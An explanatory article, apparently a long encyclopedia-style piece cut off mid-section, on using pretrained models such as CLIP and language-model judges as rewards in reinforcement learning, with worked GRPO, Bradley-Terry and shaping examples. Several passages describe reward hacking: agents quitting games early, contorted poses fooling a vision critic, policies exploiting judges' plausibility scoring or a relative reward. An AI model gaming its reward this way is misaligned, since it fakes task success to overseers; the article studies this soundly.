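# Foundation-model critics as rewards for reinforcement learning: why they need little tuning, and what relying on them costs

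## What is a foundation-model critic?

A foundation-model critic is a large pretrained model, usually a language model or a vision-language model, whose judgement of an agent's behaviour serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers train foundation models once on broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and other people then use them for many purposes. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward) that grades what it did, and shifts towards the actions that earned higher numbers. For a long time, engineers wrote a formula for the reward or asked people to compare examples of behaviour. Since about 2022, researchers have increasingly used foundation models instead. Several groups report that this worked with ordinary settings and little adjustment.

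### A robot that learns to kneel

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes training a simulated humanoid robot to kneel in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. At every time step, a neural network called the policy receives the current state and chooses how to drive the robot's joints. Formally, the policy maps each state to a probability distribution over actions, and training changes this mapping. The simulator computes how the body moves next, and the policy receives a reward $r_t$, a single number for that step. After 100 steps the episode ends and the robot starts again.

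Training pushes up the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode with later ones counting for less:

$$g = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rocamonde and colleagues set it to 0.95, so a reward twenty steps away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one. An untrained policy moves the joints more or less at random, and the robot falls over. Some falls receive slightly more reward than others, so the learning algorithm makes the movements that led to them a little more likely, and the robot tries again. The kneeling run repeated this loop for 10 million time steps, or 100,000 episodes.

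The discount factor is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and that training doesn't change. The learning rate ($6 \cdot 10^{-4}$ in this case), which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, and the number of steps are also hyperparameters. A poor choice can ruin a run, and often the only way to find out is to finish the run.

### Older sources of reward

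MuJoCo has no reward for kneeling. The stock task for this robot is standing up, and the stock reward depends on the height of the body's centre of mass. An engineer who wants kneeling has to write something new, and the usual form is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, r_{k,t}$$

One term might reward knees close to the floor, another might reward an upright torso, and a third might penalize fast movement. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that has not yet been peer reviewed, says the designer must pick the right features, get their signs right, calibrate their sizes and resolve the conflicts between them. The weights $w_k$ are also hyperparameters, and they interact. If the torso term outweighs the knee term, the robot may get more reward by standing still. If the movement penalty is too high, getting down to the floor loses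 more reward than it gains. The engineer could instead reward only a finished kneel, which is closer to the actual goal, but a policy that moves at random may never reach one, and then it has nothing to learn from.

People can also do the grading. They watch pairs of clips and say which is better, and a second network, the reward model, learns a score $R$ that reproduces their choices. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard assumption about how score and choice relate, the Bradley-Terry model:

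$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\right)}$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two clips, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first. If their scores are equal, this probability is one half, and if the first clip leads by two points, it is about 88%. The engineer no longer writes a formula but has to collect many comparisons, decide which clips to show, and train the extra network. In the generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, reward learning and policy learning alternate, so the reward keeps changing while the policy learns from it.

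A simple rule can compute the reward for some tasks, such as mathematics problems whose final answer is either right or wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), uses the common form of such a reward, which is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. This rule takes almost no compute and has no weights to balance, but it needs a reference answer for every question, which tasks such as kneeling or summarizing a book well don't have.

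### A critic that is already trained

Rocamonde and colleagues gave the task description "a humanoid robot kneeling" to a large public version of CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pictures and their captions. At each step, the simulator rendered a picture of the robot, and the reward measured how closely CLIP matched the picture to the description. Nobody wrote a reward term for the knees or labelled clips to train a reward model. CLIP stayed frozen, meaning that its weights did not change while the policy trained. This is called zero-shot use because the critic works from a description of the task without any training on that task.

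The task has no official score, so one of the authors watched 100 episodes from the finished policy and counted an episode as a success if the robot knelt for at least half of it, which it did in all 100. Relying on a single rater who is also an author weakens the evidence, and the team call their protocol basic and possibly biased, but kneeling is not hard to recognise and they published the videos.

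The same idea works on text. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-3 to train agents for simple economic games and a negotiation task. The prompt had four parts: a description of the task, the user's objective (as a description or a few examples), a written account of what the agent had just done, and a question asking whether this met the objective. A small program converted the reply to a 1 or a 0, which served as the reward. One objective was a "versatile" negotiator, which most people could recognise from an example or two, but it is far from obvious how to define one with a formula. A language model that reads and grades text in this way is called a judge.

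In a related family of methods, a language model writes the reward formula as computer code, which then computes the reward. The model does the engineer's job of writing the formula and need not run when the policy acts, so it is not a critic in the sense used here. This difference also affects trust, because an engineer can read a formula term by term and dispute how much each term counts, but nobody can check CLIP's representation of kneeling that way, since it is spread across the weights of a very large network.

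### Two meanings of "critic"

Reinforcement learning already had something called a critic. Actor-critic algorithms train two networks side by side, an actor, which is the policy, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The second network is a value function:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h} \gamma^h r_h \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

This is the average return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. (Many algorithms estimate a related quantity, the value of taking a particular action in a particular state.) The value function is learned from whatever reward is supplied, so it does not define the task. Accordingly, Kaufmann and colleagues' generic algorithm has separate sets of parameters for the policy, the "critic" and the reward.

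The kneeling run used both a foundation-model critic, the frozen CLIP model, and a value function, which its soft actor-critic algorithm learned from scratch. When the robot is halfway down, CLIP may score the image poorly because it does not look much like kneeling, but the value function can still be high because a few more steps will bring the knees to the floor. The algorithm can use later rewards to correct errors in the value function, but nothing inside the training loop will reveal errors in CLIP's score, because everything else is measured against it. From here on, "critic" means the foundation-model critic, and "value function" means the estimate of future reward.

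### Group relative policy optimisation

When the policy is a language model, a value function takes a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically another model of about the same size. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed it in *DeepSeekMath* with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many later experiments with judges also use. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, says GRPO "eliminates the value function (critic)". A GRPO run with a judge therefore has no critic in this older sense, although it depends entirely on the judge, which is a critic in the newer sense.

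For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and the reward source scores them $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of answer $i$ is how much better it did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}, \qquad \operatorname{std}(r) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\left(r_j - \operatorname{mean}(r)\right)^2}$$

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. The update makes tokens more likely if their answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Shao and colleagues write only "std" and do not specify the divisor. The version above uses $G-1$, which gives the sample standard deviation, the default for *torch.std* in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

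If one of four answers is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all four answers earn the same reward, the numerator of every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions whose answers vary little in reward. In a group of eight with seven right answers, the one wrong answer gets −2.47, whereas in a group split four and four each answer gets only ±0.94. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this extra weight as a bias. The documentation for Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a popular implementation, describes an option to turn the division off, but warns that the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the reward.

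### Words for a critic's mistakes

A critic can reject good behaviour or accept bad behaviour, and the two errors need separate measures. The true-positive rate is the share of correct behaviour that the critic accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong behaviour that it accepts. If a judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers and 20 of 100 wrong ones, its true-positive rate is 0.9 and its false-positive rate is 0.2. Some critics, such as CLIP, give a continuous score, so both rates depend on the threshold above which a score counts as acceptance. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates.

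Suppose the judge gives a false positive in the group of four, passing one of the three wrong answers. The rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, and the advantages become 0.87, 0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. Training now reinforces the wrong answer, which should have had an advantage of −0.5, as strongly as the right one. The right answer's advantage falls to a little more than half of what it would have been.

To count such errors, a researcher must compare the critic with a better measure of success, usually called the gold reward. Kwon and colleagues built true reward functions for most of their tasks. They used them to check the language model's verdicts and the finished agents, but not when training agents with the critic. No such function existed for kneeling, so a person had to watch the episodes.

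Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing the intended task any better. It is older than foundation models, and the cases that Kaufmann and colleagues collect include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. With a vision-language critic, the equivalent would be a contorted pose that scores well against "a humanoid robot kneeling" but that no person would call kneeling. A critic might make that mistake on one picture in a million and still do very well on an ordinary test set. But because training searches for high scores, it may well find that picture over millions of steps.

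### A short history

The idea took hold in language models first. *VLM-RM* (Lindner, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a plain-language account of the kneeling work, points to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which language models supervise other language models and people contribute little more than a written set of principles. Also in 2022, a group working with Minecraft used a CLIP-style model to supply rewards, but only after training it on a large amount of data from the game. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (2024), a survey, credits Kwon and colleagues (2023) with the first use of a large language model to design rewards for a reinforcement-learning agent. The kneeling robot followed in October 2023, and that December *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli and colleagues, 2023) used an off-the-shelf CLIP model to train a single agent for thousands of goals stated in language.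 The work on language models has since led to the judges of 2026, which grade written answers where no rule can. In robotics, recent work has partly returned to specialised training. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* covers RoboReward, Large Reward Models and Dopamine-Reward, which all give the reward model robotics-specific training, largely so that it can grade progress through a task and not just the likeness between one picture and one sentence.

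## How does a pretrained model produce a reward?

In the kneeling run, the policy received one number from CLIP at every step. Few foundation models produce such a number by themselves. CLIP's encoders output long vectors, and a language model outputs text, so every method needs a way to turn that output into a reward. Four designs cover most of the published work, and they differ in what the pretrained model takes as input and in how much else has to be trained.

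| Design | What goes into the pretrained model | What comes out | What else needs training, apart from the policy and any value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | an image and a sentence describing the task | a cosine | nothing |
| Distilled preferences | two observations and the task | a choice between them | a small reward network |
| Direct verdict | one answer or image, and a question about it | yes or no, or a score | usually nothing, sometimes two calibration numbers |
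| Shaping | the current image and an image of the goal | an estimate of how near success is | nothing |

### Similarity between an image and a sentence

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and both lists have the same length, so a program can compare the embedding of an image with that of a sentence. CLIP's own training moved the embeddings of matching images and captions closer together and pushed mismatched ones apart. Rocamonde and colleagues use this closeness as the reward. If $l$ is the task sentence and $\psi(s)$ is the image that the simulator renders from state $s$, then

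$$R_{\text{CLIP}}(s) = \frac{\text{CLIP}_L(l) \cdot \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\lVert \text{CLIP}_L(l) \rVert \, \lVert \text{CLIP}_I(\psi(s)) \rVert}$$

The reward is the cosine of the angle between the image embedding and the sentence embedding. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The sentence never changes, so the program embeds it once. The policy acts without any reward while its transitions (state, action, next state) collect in a buffer. After enough transitions have collected (3,200 in the humanoid runs), CLIP embeds their images as a batch, the program attaches the cosines as rewards, and ordinary soft actor-critic updates follow.

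An image of the robot contains much more than its pose. The colour of the floor and the angle of the camera also affect the embedding, and so they can affect the cosine. To reduce this, Rocamonde and colleagues propose a variant called goal-baseline regularisation, which needs a second sentence describing the scene without the goal. For kneeling, this baseline is just "a humanoid robot". Let $g$, $b$ and $s$ be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $b$ and $g$. The reward becomes

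$$R_{\text{reg}}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} \left\lVert \alpha \, \text{proj}_L s + (1-\alpha)\, s - g \right\rVert^2$$

where $\text{proj}_L s$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$, and the strength $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain cosine again, because $\lVert s - g \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, s \cdot g$ for vectors of length 1. At $\alpha = 1$ only the position along the line from baseline to goal matters.

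A two-dimensional example shows the effect, though real embeddings have far more dimensions. Suppose the baseline is at $(1, 0)$, the goal is at $(0, 1)$, and two images have embeddings $A = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $B = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Both have a cosine of 0.8 with the goal, so the plain reward is the same for both. The nearest points on the line are $(0.4, 0.6)$ for $A$ and $(-0.2, 1.2)$ for $B$. The rewards for $A$ and $B$ are 0.84 and 0.96 at $\alpha = 1$, and 0.83 and 0.92 at $\alpha = 0.5$. $B$ gets the higher reward because most of its difference from the goal lies across the line, and the projection discards that part, while most of $A$'s difference lies along the line, towards the baseline.

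The projection helps if the part it discards encodes the colour of the floor, but it hides a real failure if that part encodes whether the robot has tipped over. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that the direction from baseline to goal may not capture everything relevant, so they leave $\alpha$ as a hyperparameter. They set it to 0 in their main humanoid runs, including the successful kneeling run, and so used the plain cosine similarity.

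This design scores each image alone, so it suits goals that a still picture can show. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes such similarity rewards as often inconsistent and heavily dependent on the task's wording.

### A small network fitted to the model's choices

A model that gives erratic scores may still pick the better of two observations. In the second design, a foundation model makes many such choices, and a small network $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, learns scores that reproduce them. The Bradley-Terry model from the previous section links the scores to the choices, with the foundation model replacing the human rater. Let $P_\phi$ be the probability, computed from the network's scores for a pair of observations, that the first is chosen.

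Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, fit the network by minimising a loss over a set of labelled pairs. Write $q = 1$ if the foundation model chose the first observation, $q = 0$ if it chose the second, and $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ if it preferred neither. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\, q \log P_\phi + (1-q) \log (1 - P_\phi) \,\big]$$

Suppose the network scores the first observation 1 and the second 0, which gives the first a 73% chance of winning. If the foundation model also chose the first, the loss on this pair is 0.31, and a small update widens the gap in scores. If it chose the second, the loss is 1.31, and a larger update narrows the gap. If it chose neither, the loss is 0.81 and would reach its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were equal. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons don't determine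 the reward's zero point. Klissarov and colleagues set it afterwards by subtracting the mean, and they also divide by the standard deviation.

Motif was tested on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game from 1987 that generates new levels for each playthrough. NetHack prints a short message, such as "You kill the newt!", on 10 to 20% of its screens, and Motif treats these messages as captions. The method has three phases.

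In the annotation phase, the team collected about ten million observations from an existing NetHack agent at many stages of training and levels of skill, then sampled 500,000 pairs. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, was given the two messages from each pair, but not the map or the agent's actions. The prompt told it to write down relevant knowledge of NetHack, analyse both messages, and then answer 1, 2 or none. A program searched the reply for the answer, prompted the model again if it found none, and dropped the pair if the second attempt also failed. In one published reply, Llama 2 chose a message mentioning "a staircase up" over "It's solid stone", reasoning that a staircase may lead deeper into the dungeon. That reasoning is wrong because a staircase up leads away from the deeper levels, but the choice is probably still right, since finding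 a staircase is probably better than walking into a wall.

In the reward phase, a small convolutional network processed the messages character by character and learned to reproduce Llama 2's choices. It gave the highest scores to messages such as "The door opens." and "You descend the stairs." Klissarov and colleagues noticed a general bias towards longer messages, which is unrelated to playing well.

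In the last phase, a policy played the game and received the network's score as reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward with a weight on each. Llama 2 had no further part in the run. The policy did not receive the raw score, however, but a corrected one:

$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon] \cdot \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^\beta}$$

Here $m$ is the message, $\epsilon$ is a threshold, and $N(m)$ counts how often the message has appeared in the current episode. Klissarov and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to the median score, so the lower half of the messages get no reward. This removes noise from Llama 2's less reliable choices, but also some information. For example, messages about kicking the player's own kitten are among the lowest scored, but after the correction they get zero, so the reward no longer discourages kicking it.

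The count correction uses $\beta = 3$, so a message with a score of 1.6 earns 1.6 the first time, 0.2 the second and 0.06 the third. Without the correction, the policy fell into endless loops. Llama 2 rates finding armour and weapons highly, as a human player would, but in this version of the task the agent had no action for using them, so it kept returning to them.

Editing a sentence of the prompt and having Llama 2 relabel the same pairs changes what Motif rewards. With an instruction to prefer combat, the network learned to favour, among other things, the message for confirming an attack on the little dog.

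Many tasks have no messages to read, so Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to images in *RL-VLM-F*, with GPT-4V or Gemini making the choices. They used it on tasks such as folding a cloth, where the state is hard to describe in words or code. The first prompt gives the model two images and asks what each shows and whether one achieves the goal better. The second repeats those questions with the model's answers and asks for a single label, which is 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference. Wang and colleagues say that only the description of the goal in the prompts changes between tasks.

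RL-VLM-F drops pairs labelled −1, whereas Motif keeps its undecided pairs and uses them to bring the two scores closer. More importantly, Motif finishes its reward network before the policy starts to learn, while RL-VLM-F starts with a random policy and a random reward network and trains them in turn. The policy acts and fills a buffer with images, the vision-language model compares random pairs from that buffer, and the reward network learns from the new labels. The algorithm then recomputes the reward of every stored transition, because the old rewards came from an earlier version of the network. Alternating in this way gives the reward network examples of what the current policy does, which Motif's fixed dataset may lack if the policy finds something new. The drawback is that the reward changes while the policy learns from it.

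Both methods give each observation a fixed score, which doesn't work for some tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy task called RingWorld, where the agent must keep moving clockwise around a closed loop. Each position would have to score higher than the one before it, so after a full circle the starting position would have to score higher than itself. With fixed scores, the best the agent can do is stop at the highest-scoring position.

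VLM-AR3L (published in July 2026) therefore fits two networks to the same set of choices from a frozen vision-language model. The absolute network scores single observations, as in RL-VLM-F. The relative network takes two observations and outputs the probability that the first is better. During policy training, it compares the current observation with one from $k$ steps earlier, once in each order. Call the probability that the current one is better $p^+$ and the probability that the earlier one is better $p^-$. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, the relative reward is

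$$R_{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > \tau \text{ and } p^- < 1 - \tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > \tau \text{ and } p^+ < 1 - \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.8$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.15 give a reward of 1, but 0.9 and 0.3 give no reward because the second comparison does not confirm the first strongly enough. The policy's total reward is a weighted average of the absolute and relative parts. On the ring, every clockwise step can now earn a reward, since no position needs a fixed rank.

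A reward network trained to imitate a foundation model's judgements inherits the model's errors and can add its own. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* skips the reward network and trains the policy directly on the foundation model's preferences.

### A direct verdict

The third design prompts the model for a judgement and derives the reward from its reply. Kwon and colleagues turned GPT-3's answers into a 1 or a 0. As a comparison for RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues instead had the vision-language model rate single images from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfectly achieved goal, and trained a network to reproduce the ratings. Policies trained this way did worse than those trained on pairwise choices.

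A rubric splits the verdict into smaller questions. For a book summary, these might be whether it names the main character, whether it covers the ending, and whether it invents events. A language model judges each item, and a program combines the marks in a weighted sum, as in a hand-written reward. The marks show why an answer scored badly, but someone has to write the items and decide how much each one counts.

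A plain yes or no also discards information, because a language model may be nearly certain or close to undecided when it answers. Before choosing each token, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and higher logits mean more probable tokens. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, builds a reward from two of them. The judge reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the final answer of this solution correct? Answer Yes or No." The reward is

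$$R = \sigma(aG + b), \qquad G = \text{logit}(\text{Yes}) - \text{logit}(\text{No}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

If the logits are 5 for "Yes" and 3 for "No", then $G = 2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the reward is 0.88, which is the probability of "Yes" when the model has to choose between the two words. Language models are often too confident, so Wang fits $a$ and $b$ for each judge on sample answers before training starts and keeps the judge frozen. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -0.6$, for example, the same logits would give a reward of 0.60.

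GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so small differences between graded rewards can produce large updates. Suppose the judge would output yes for all four answers in a group. With rewards of 1 and 0, they all receive 1 and the policy learns nothing from them. With graded rewards of 0.82, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, the advantages are 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The update is nearly as strong as for one right answer among three wrong ones, although the judge's confidence varied by only 0.03. This gives the policy a signal it would otherwise have missed if the small differences reflect correctness, but trains it on style if they reflect style.

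Wang's judge is not given a reference answer, and he points out that such a judge scores plausibility rather than correctness. In one of his examples, the problem is to find how many pictures three children drew. The solution correctly finds 5, 8 and 28 but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters gave it 0.82, which counted as acceptance. The judge would have had to redo the sum to catch the mistake.

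If the prompt had included the reference answer, the judge would only have had to compare 31 with 41. Checking whether an answer matches a reference is much easier than deciding whether it is right, and leaves less room for a fluent but wrong argument. But someone must supply a reference for every question, and if the answers are plain numbers, a simple rule can compare them without a judge. A judge with a reference is most useful where correct answers can take many forms, such as a short explanation or an algebraic expression, though it can still accept a loose paraphrase that changes the meaning. Where no reference exists, as with most essays, a judge may be able to measure only plausibility.

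### Prior knowledge as shaping

If a model judges success only at the end of an episode, a policy that moves at random may never earn the reward, just as it may never earn one for a finished kneel. *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem by using three pretrained models at once.

The success model decides whether the task is done. On real robots, GPT-4V looked at the final image of each attempt and gave a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. GPT-4V often misread simulated images, so the runs in simulation used the simulator's own success signal. The value model estimates how close the robot is to success. For this, Ye and colleagues used VIP, which makes the estimate from the current image and an image of the goal. The policy model proposes actions. On the real robots, GPT-4V did this by writing short programs that used ready-made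 skills such as grasping and rotating.

Only the success and value models enter the reward, which is

$$R = 100 \, M_R(s) + F(s, s'), \qquad F(s, s') = \gamma M_V(s') - M_V(s)$$

Here $M_R$ is the success model's verdict, $M_V$ is the value model's estimate, $s$ is the current state and $s'$ is the next one. The policy model affects the training loss instead, through a penalty that keeps the policy's actions near the proposed ones. Another term in the loss makes the policy imitate its own successful attempts. On five real tasks, the finished policies succeeded far more often than the programs GPT-4V wrote.

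Adding $F$ is a form of reward shaping, which means adding reward to speed up learning. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that an arbitrary addition can change which policy is best. Suppose success earns 1 and ends the episode, and the value estimate is 0.2 when the robot's hand is far from a button and 0.6 when it is near. If the robot received this estimate as a bonus at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, hovering near the button forever would earn $0.6 / (1 - 0.99) = 60$. Pressing it would earn 1 and end the bonuses. A success reward of 100 would fix this case, but only because it exceeds 60.

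Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by paying for changes in the estimate. It takes any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Ye and colleagues use the value model as $\Phi$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big( \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

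If the final state has zero potential, or if the task never ends and $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left. This term is the same for every policy that starts in the same state, so it doesn't change how the policies rank.

In the button example, moving closer now gives a reward of $0.99 \cdot 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.394$, and moving away again gives $-0.402$, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Hovering near the button gives $-0.006$ per step, which adds up to a discounted total of $-0.6$ over an endless episode. Pressing the button also gives a shaping reward of $-0.6$, because it moves the robot to a final state with a potential of zero. Since the shaping total is the same either way, the success reward determines which choice is better.

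The same result holds for single actions. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. With shaping, it becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action, so shaping doesn't change which action is best.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which traces the theorem to Ng and colleagues in 1999, limits the guarantee to tasks that never end or that finish in an absorbing state, which the agent can't leave. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the leftover $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ adds a small reward for finishing near the goal. The classical theorem also assumes that the potential doesn't change during training.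 A frozen value model meets this condition, but a reward network that keeps learning, like RL-VLM-F's, would not.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) separates shaping, which adds to a task reward, from methods that replace it. The CLIP cosine and the judge's verdict replace it, so there is no original best policy to preserve. Motif adds its score to the game's reward in some runs, but not in potential-based form, so the best policy for the sum may not be the best for the game. VLM-AR3L's relative reward resembles a potential difference in that it rewards progress, but a policy could, in principle, exploit it by retreating so gradually that each comparison falls below the threshold and incurs no penalty, then advancing quickly for a reward of 1 and repeating the cycle.

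Even when all the conditions hold, potential-based shaping preserves only the policy that is best under the original success signal. When Ye and colleagues tested GPT-4V on a plant-watering task, it accepted a quarter of the failed attempts as successes because it had trouble judging which way the spout pointed. If a policy pours in the wrong direction and GPT-4V accepts the attempt, the policy receives the full reward of 100, with or without shaping.

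## Why should such a critic need little tuning, and has it?

Tuning a reinforcement-learning run means repeating it with different hyperparameters until one version works. At 10 million steps per run, trying five learning rates for the kneeling robot takes 50 million steps, and at most one of the five policies is kept. Groups that use foundation models as the reward often report doing very little tuning. There are good reasons to expect a frozen critic to need less tuning than the alternatives, but they apply only to the reward, not to the learning algorithm's own settings. The experiments mostly fit this expectation, though they test it less directly than some of the papers' wording suggests.

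### What a frozen critic removes

Suppose an engineer writes a kneeling reward with three weighted terms. Multiplying all three weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, so the engineer can fix one weight at 1 and search over the other two. Five candidate values for each give 25 combinations, and the only sure way to compare them is to train a policy on each. A CLIP reward replaces the weights with a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The sentence may be a bad choice, but anyone can read it and see roughly what behavior it describes, while the effect of weights such as 0.3 and 2 is hard to judge until a training run has finished.

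A reward model trained on human choices avoids those weights but has its own hyperparameters, such as network size, learning rate and retraining frequency. A frozen critic that scores behaviour directly has none of these. Motif and RL-VLM-F don't need human labels, but they still train a reward network and so still have its hyperparameters.

A frozen critic also keeps the reward function fixed during training. If a reward model keeps learning, the same pose can earn 0.4 early in training and 0.7 later, which leaves a value function trained on the earlier rewards out of date. CLIP gives a picture the same reward at step 1 and at step 10 million, so a drop in the reward curve must come from the policy. Scores from different runs are comparable too, and Rocamonde and colleagues relied on this when they used the CLIP reward to pick which saved policy to evaluate. A language-model judge that samples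 its reply can give two different verdicts on the same answer, but the probability of each verdict doesn't change during the run.

Another reason, which the papers don't stress, is that a cosine reward has the same range for every task. It lies between −1 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the return stays between −20 and 20, whether the sentence describes kneeling or the splits. Hand-written rewards for those two tasks could easily differ in size by a factor of a hundred. In many algorithms the best learning rate depends on the size of the rewards, so with a cosine reward, settings that work for one sentence have a fair chance of working for the next.

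The learning algorithm may still need tuning for each task. Rocamonde and colleagues used soft actor-critic with a CLIP reward for both the humanoid and MountainCar, a benchmark in which a weak car must first roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. But they set the discount factor to 0.95 for the humanoid and 0.9999 for the car, and the humanoid's learning rate was six times higher. A reward 100 steps away counts 0.6% as much as an immediate one at a discount factor of 0.95, and 99% as much at 0.9999. A task that begins with a move away from the goal probably needs the higher value, and a better critic of the final position wouldn't change that.

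### What GRPO does to the size of a score

With GRPO, the argument about reward size becomes exact. Suppose one judge gives an answer the score $r_i$ and another gives $c\,r_i + d$, where $c$ is any positive number and $d$ is any number at all. The second judge might mark out of 100 and not out of 10, or might start every answer with five free points. The group's mean becomes $c \operatorname{mean}(r) + d$ and its standard deviation becomes $c \operatorname{std}(r)$, so the advantage is

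$$\hat{A}'_i = \frac{(c\,r_i + d) - (c \operatorname{mean}(r) + d)}{c \operatorname{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} = \hat{A}_i$$

Both $c$ and $d$ cancel. The first two rows below show this for groups of four answers.

| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4, 6 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| 20, 40, 40, 60 | −1.22, 0, 0, 1.22 |
| 4, 16, 16, 36 | −1.06, −0.15, −0.15, 1.36 |
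| 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |

An engineer can therefore replace a judge that scores out of 10 with one that scores out of 100 and keep the same learning rate. The constants can even differ between prompts, because GRPO normalises each group separately. A judge that scores poems harshly and letters generously does no harm by that alone, since GRPO compares each poem only with others written for the same prompt.

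Two judges that agree on every ranking can still produce different policies, because the cancellation covers scale and offset but not the spacing of the scores. The third row shows the scores from the first row squared. The order is the same, but the best answer now stands out more, and the two middle answers, which had no effect before, become slightly less likely.

The last row shows the price. As with the judge whose confidence varied by only 0.03, a trivial lead earns a strong update, in this case exactly the one that a lone right answer among four would get, even if the extra tenth of a point came from chance in the judge's reply. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but it is far too small to help here.)

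Turning off the division by the standard deviation would shrink the last answer's advantage to 0.075, but then someone would have to match the learning rate to the judge's marking scale again.

### Where the size still matters

GRPO cancels the scale of the total reward, but not the relative scales of the terms that make it up. Suppose a judge scores four answers 2, 4, 4 and 6, and a separate rule subtracts 0.5 from the last answer because it is too long. The totals are 2, 4, 4 and 5.5, and the last answer still gets the highest advantage, 1.13. If the judge had scored the same answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the totals would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the last answer would get the lowest advantage, −1.17, even though only the judge's units changed. So when a critic's score is one of several terms, it needs a weight, which has to be tuned as it would be in a hand-written reward.

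An entropy bonus is a sum of this kind, though it is less obvious. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in the kneeling run, adds a reward for acting unpredictably, so that the policy keeps exploring:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \big( r_t + \lambda \, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) \big)$$

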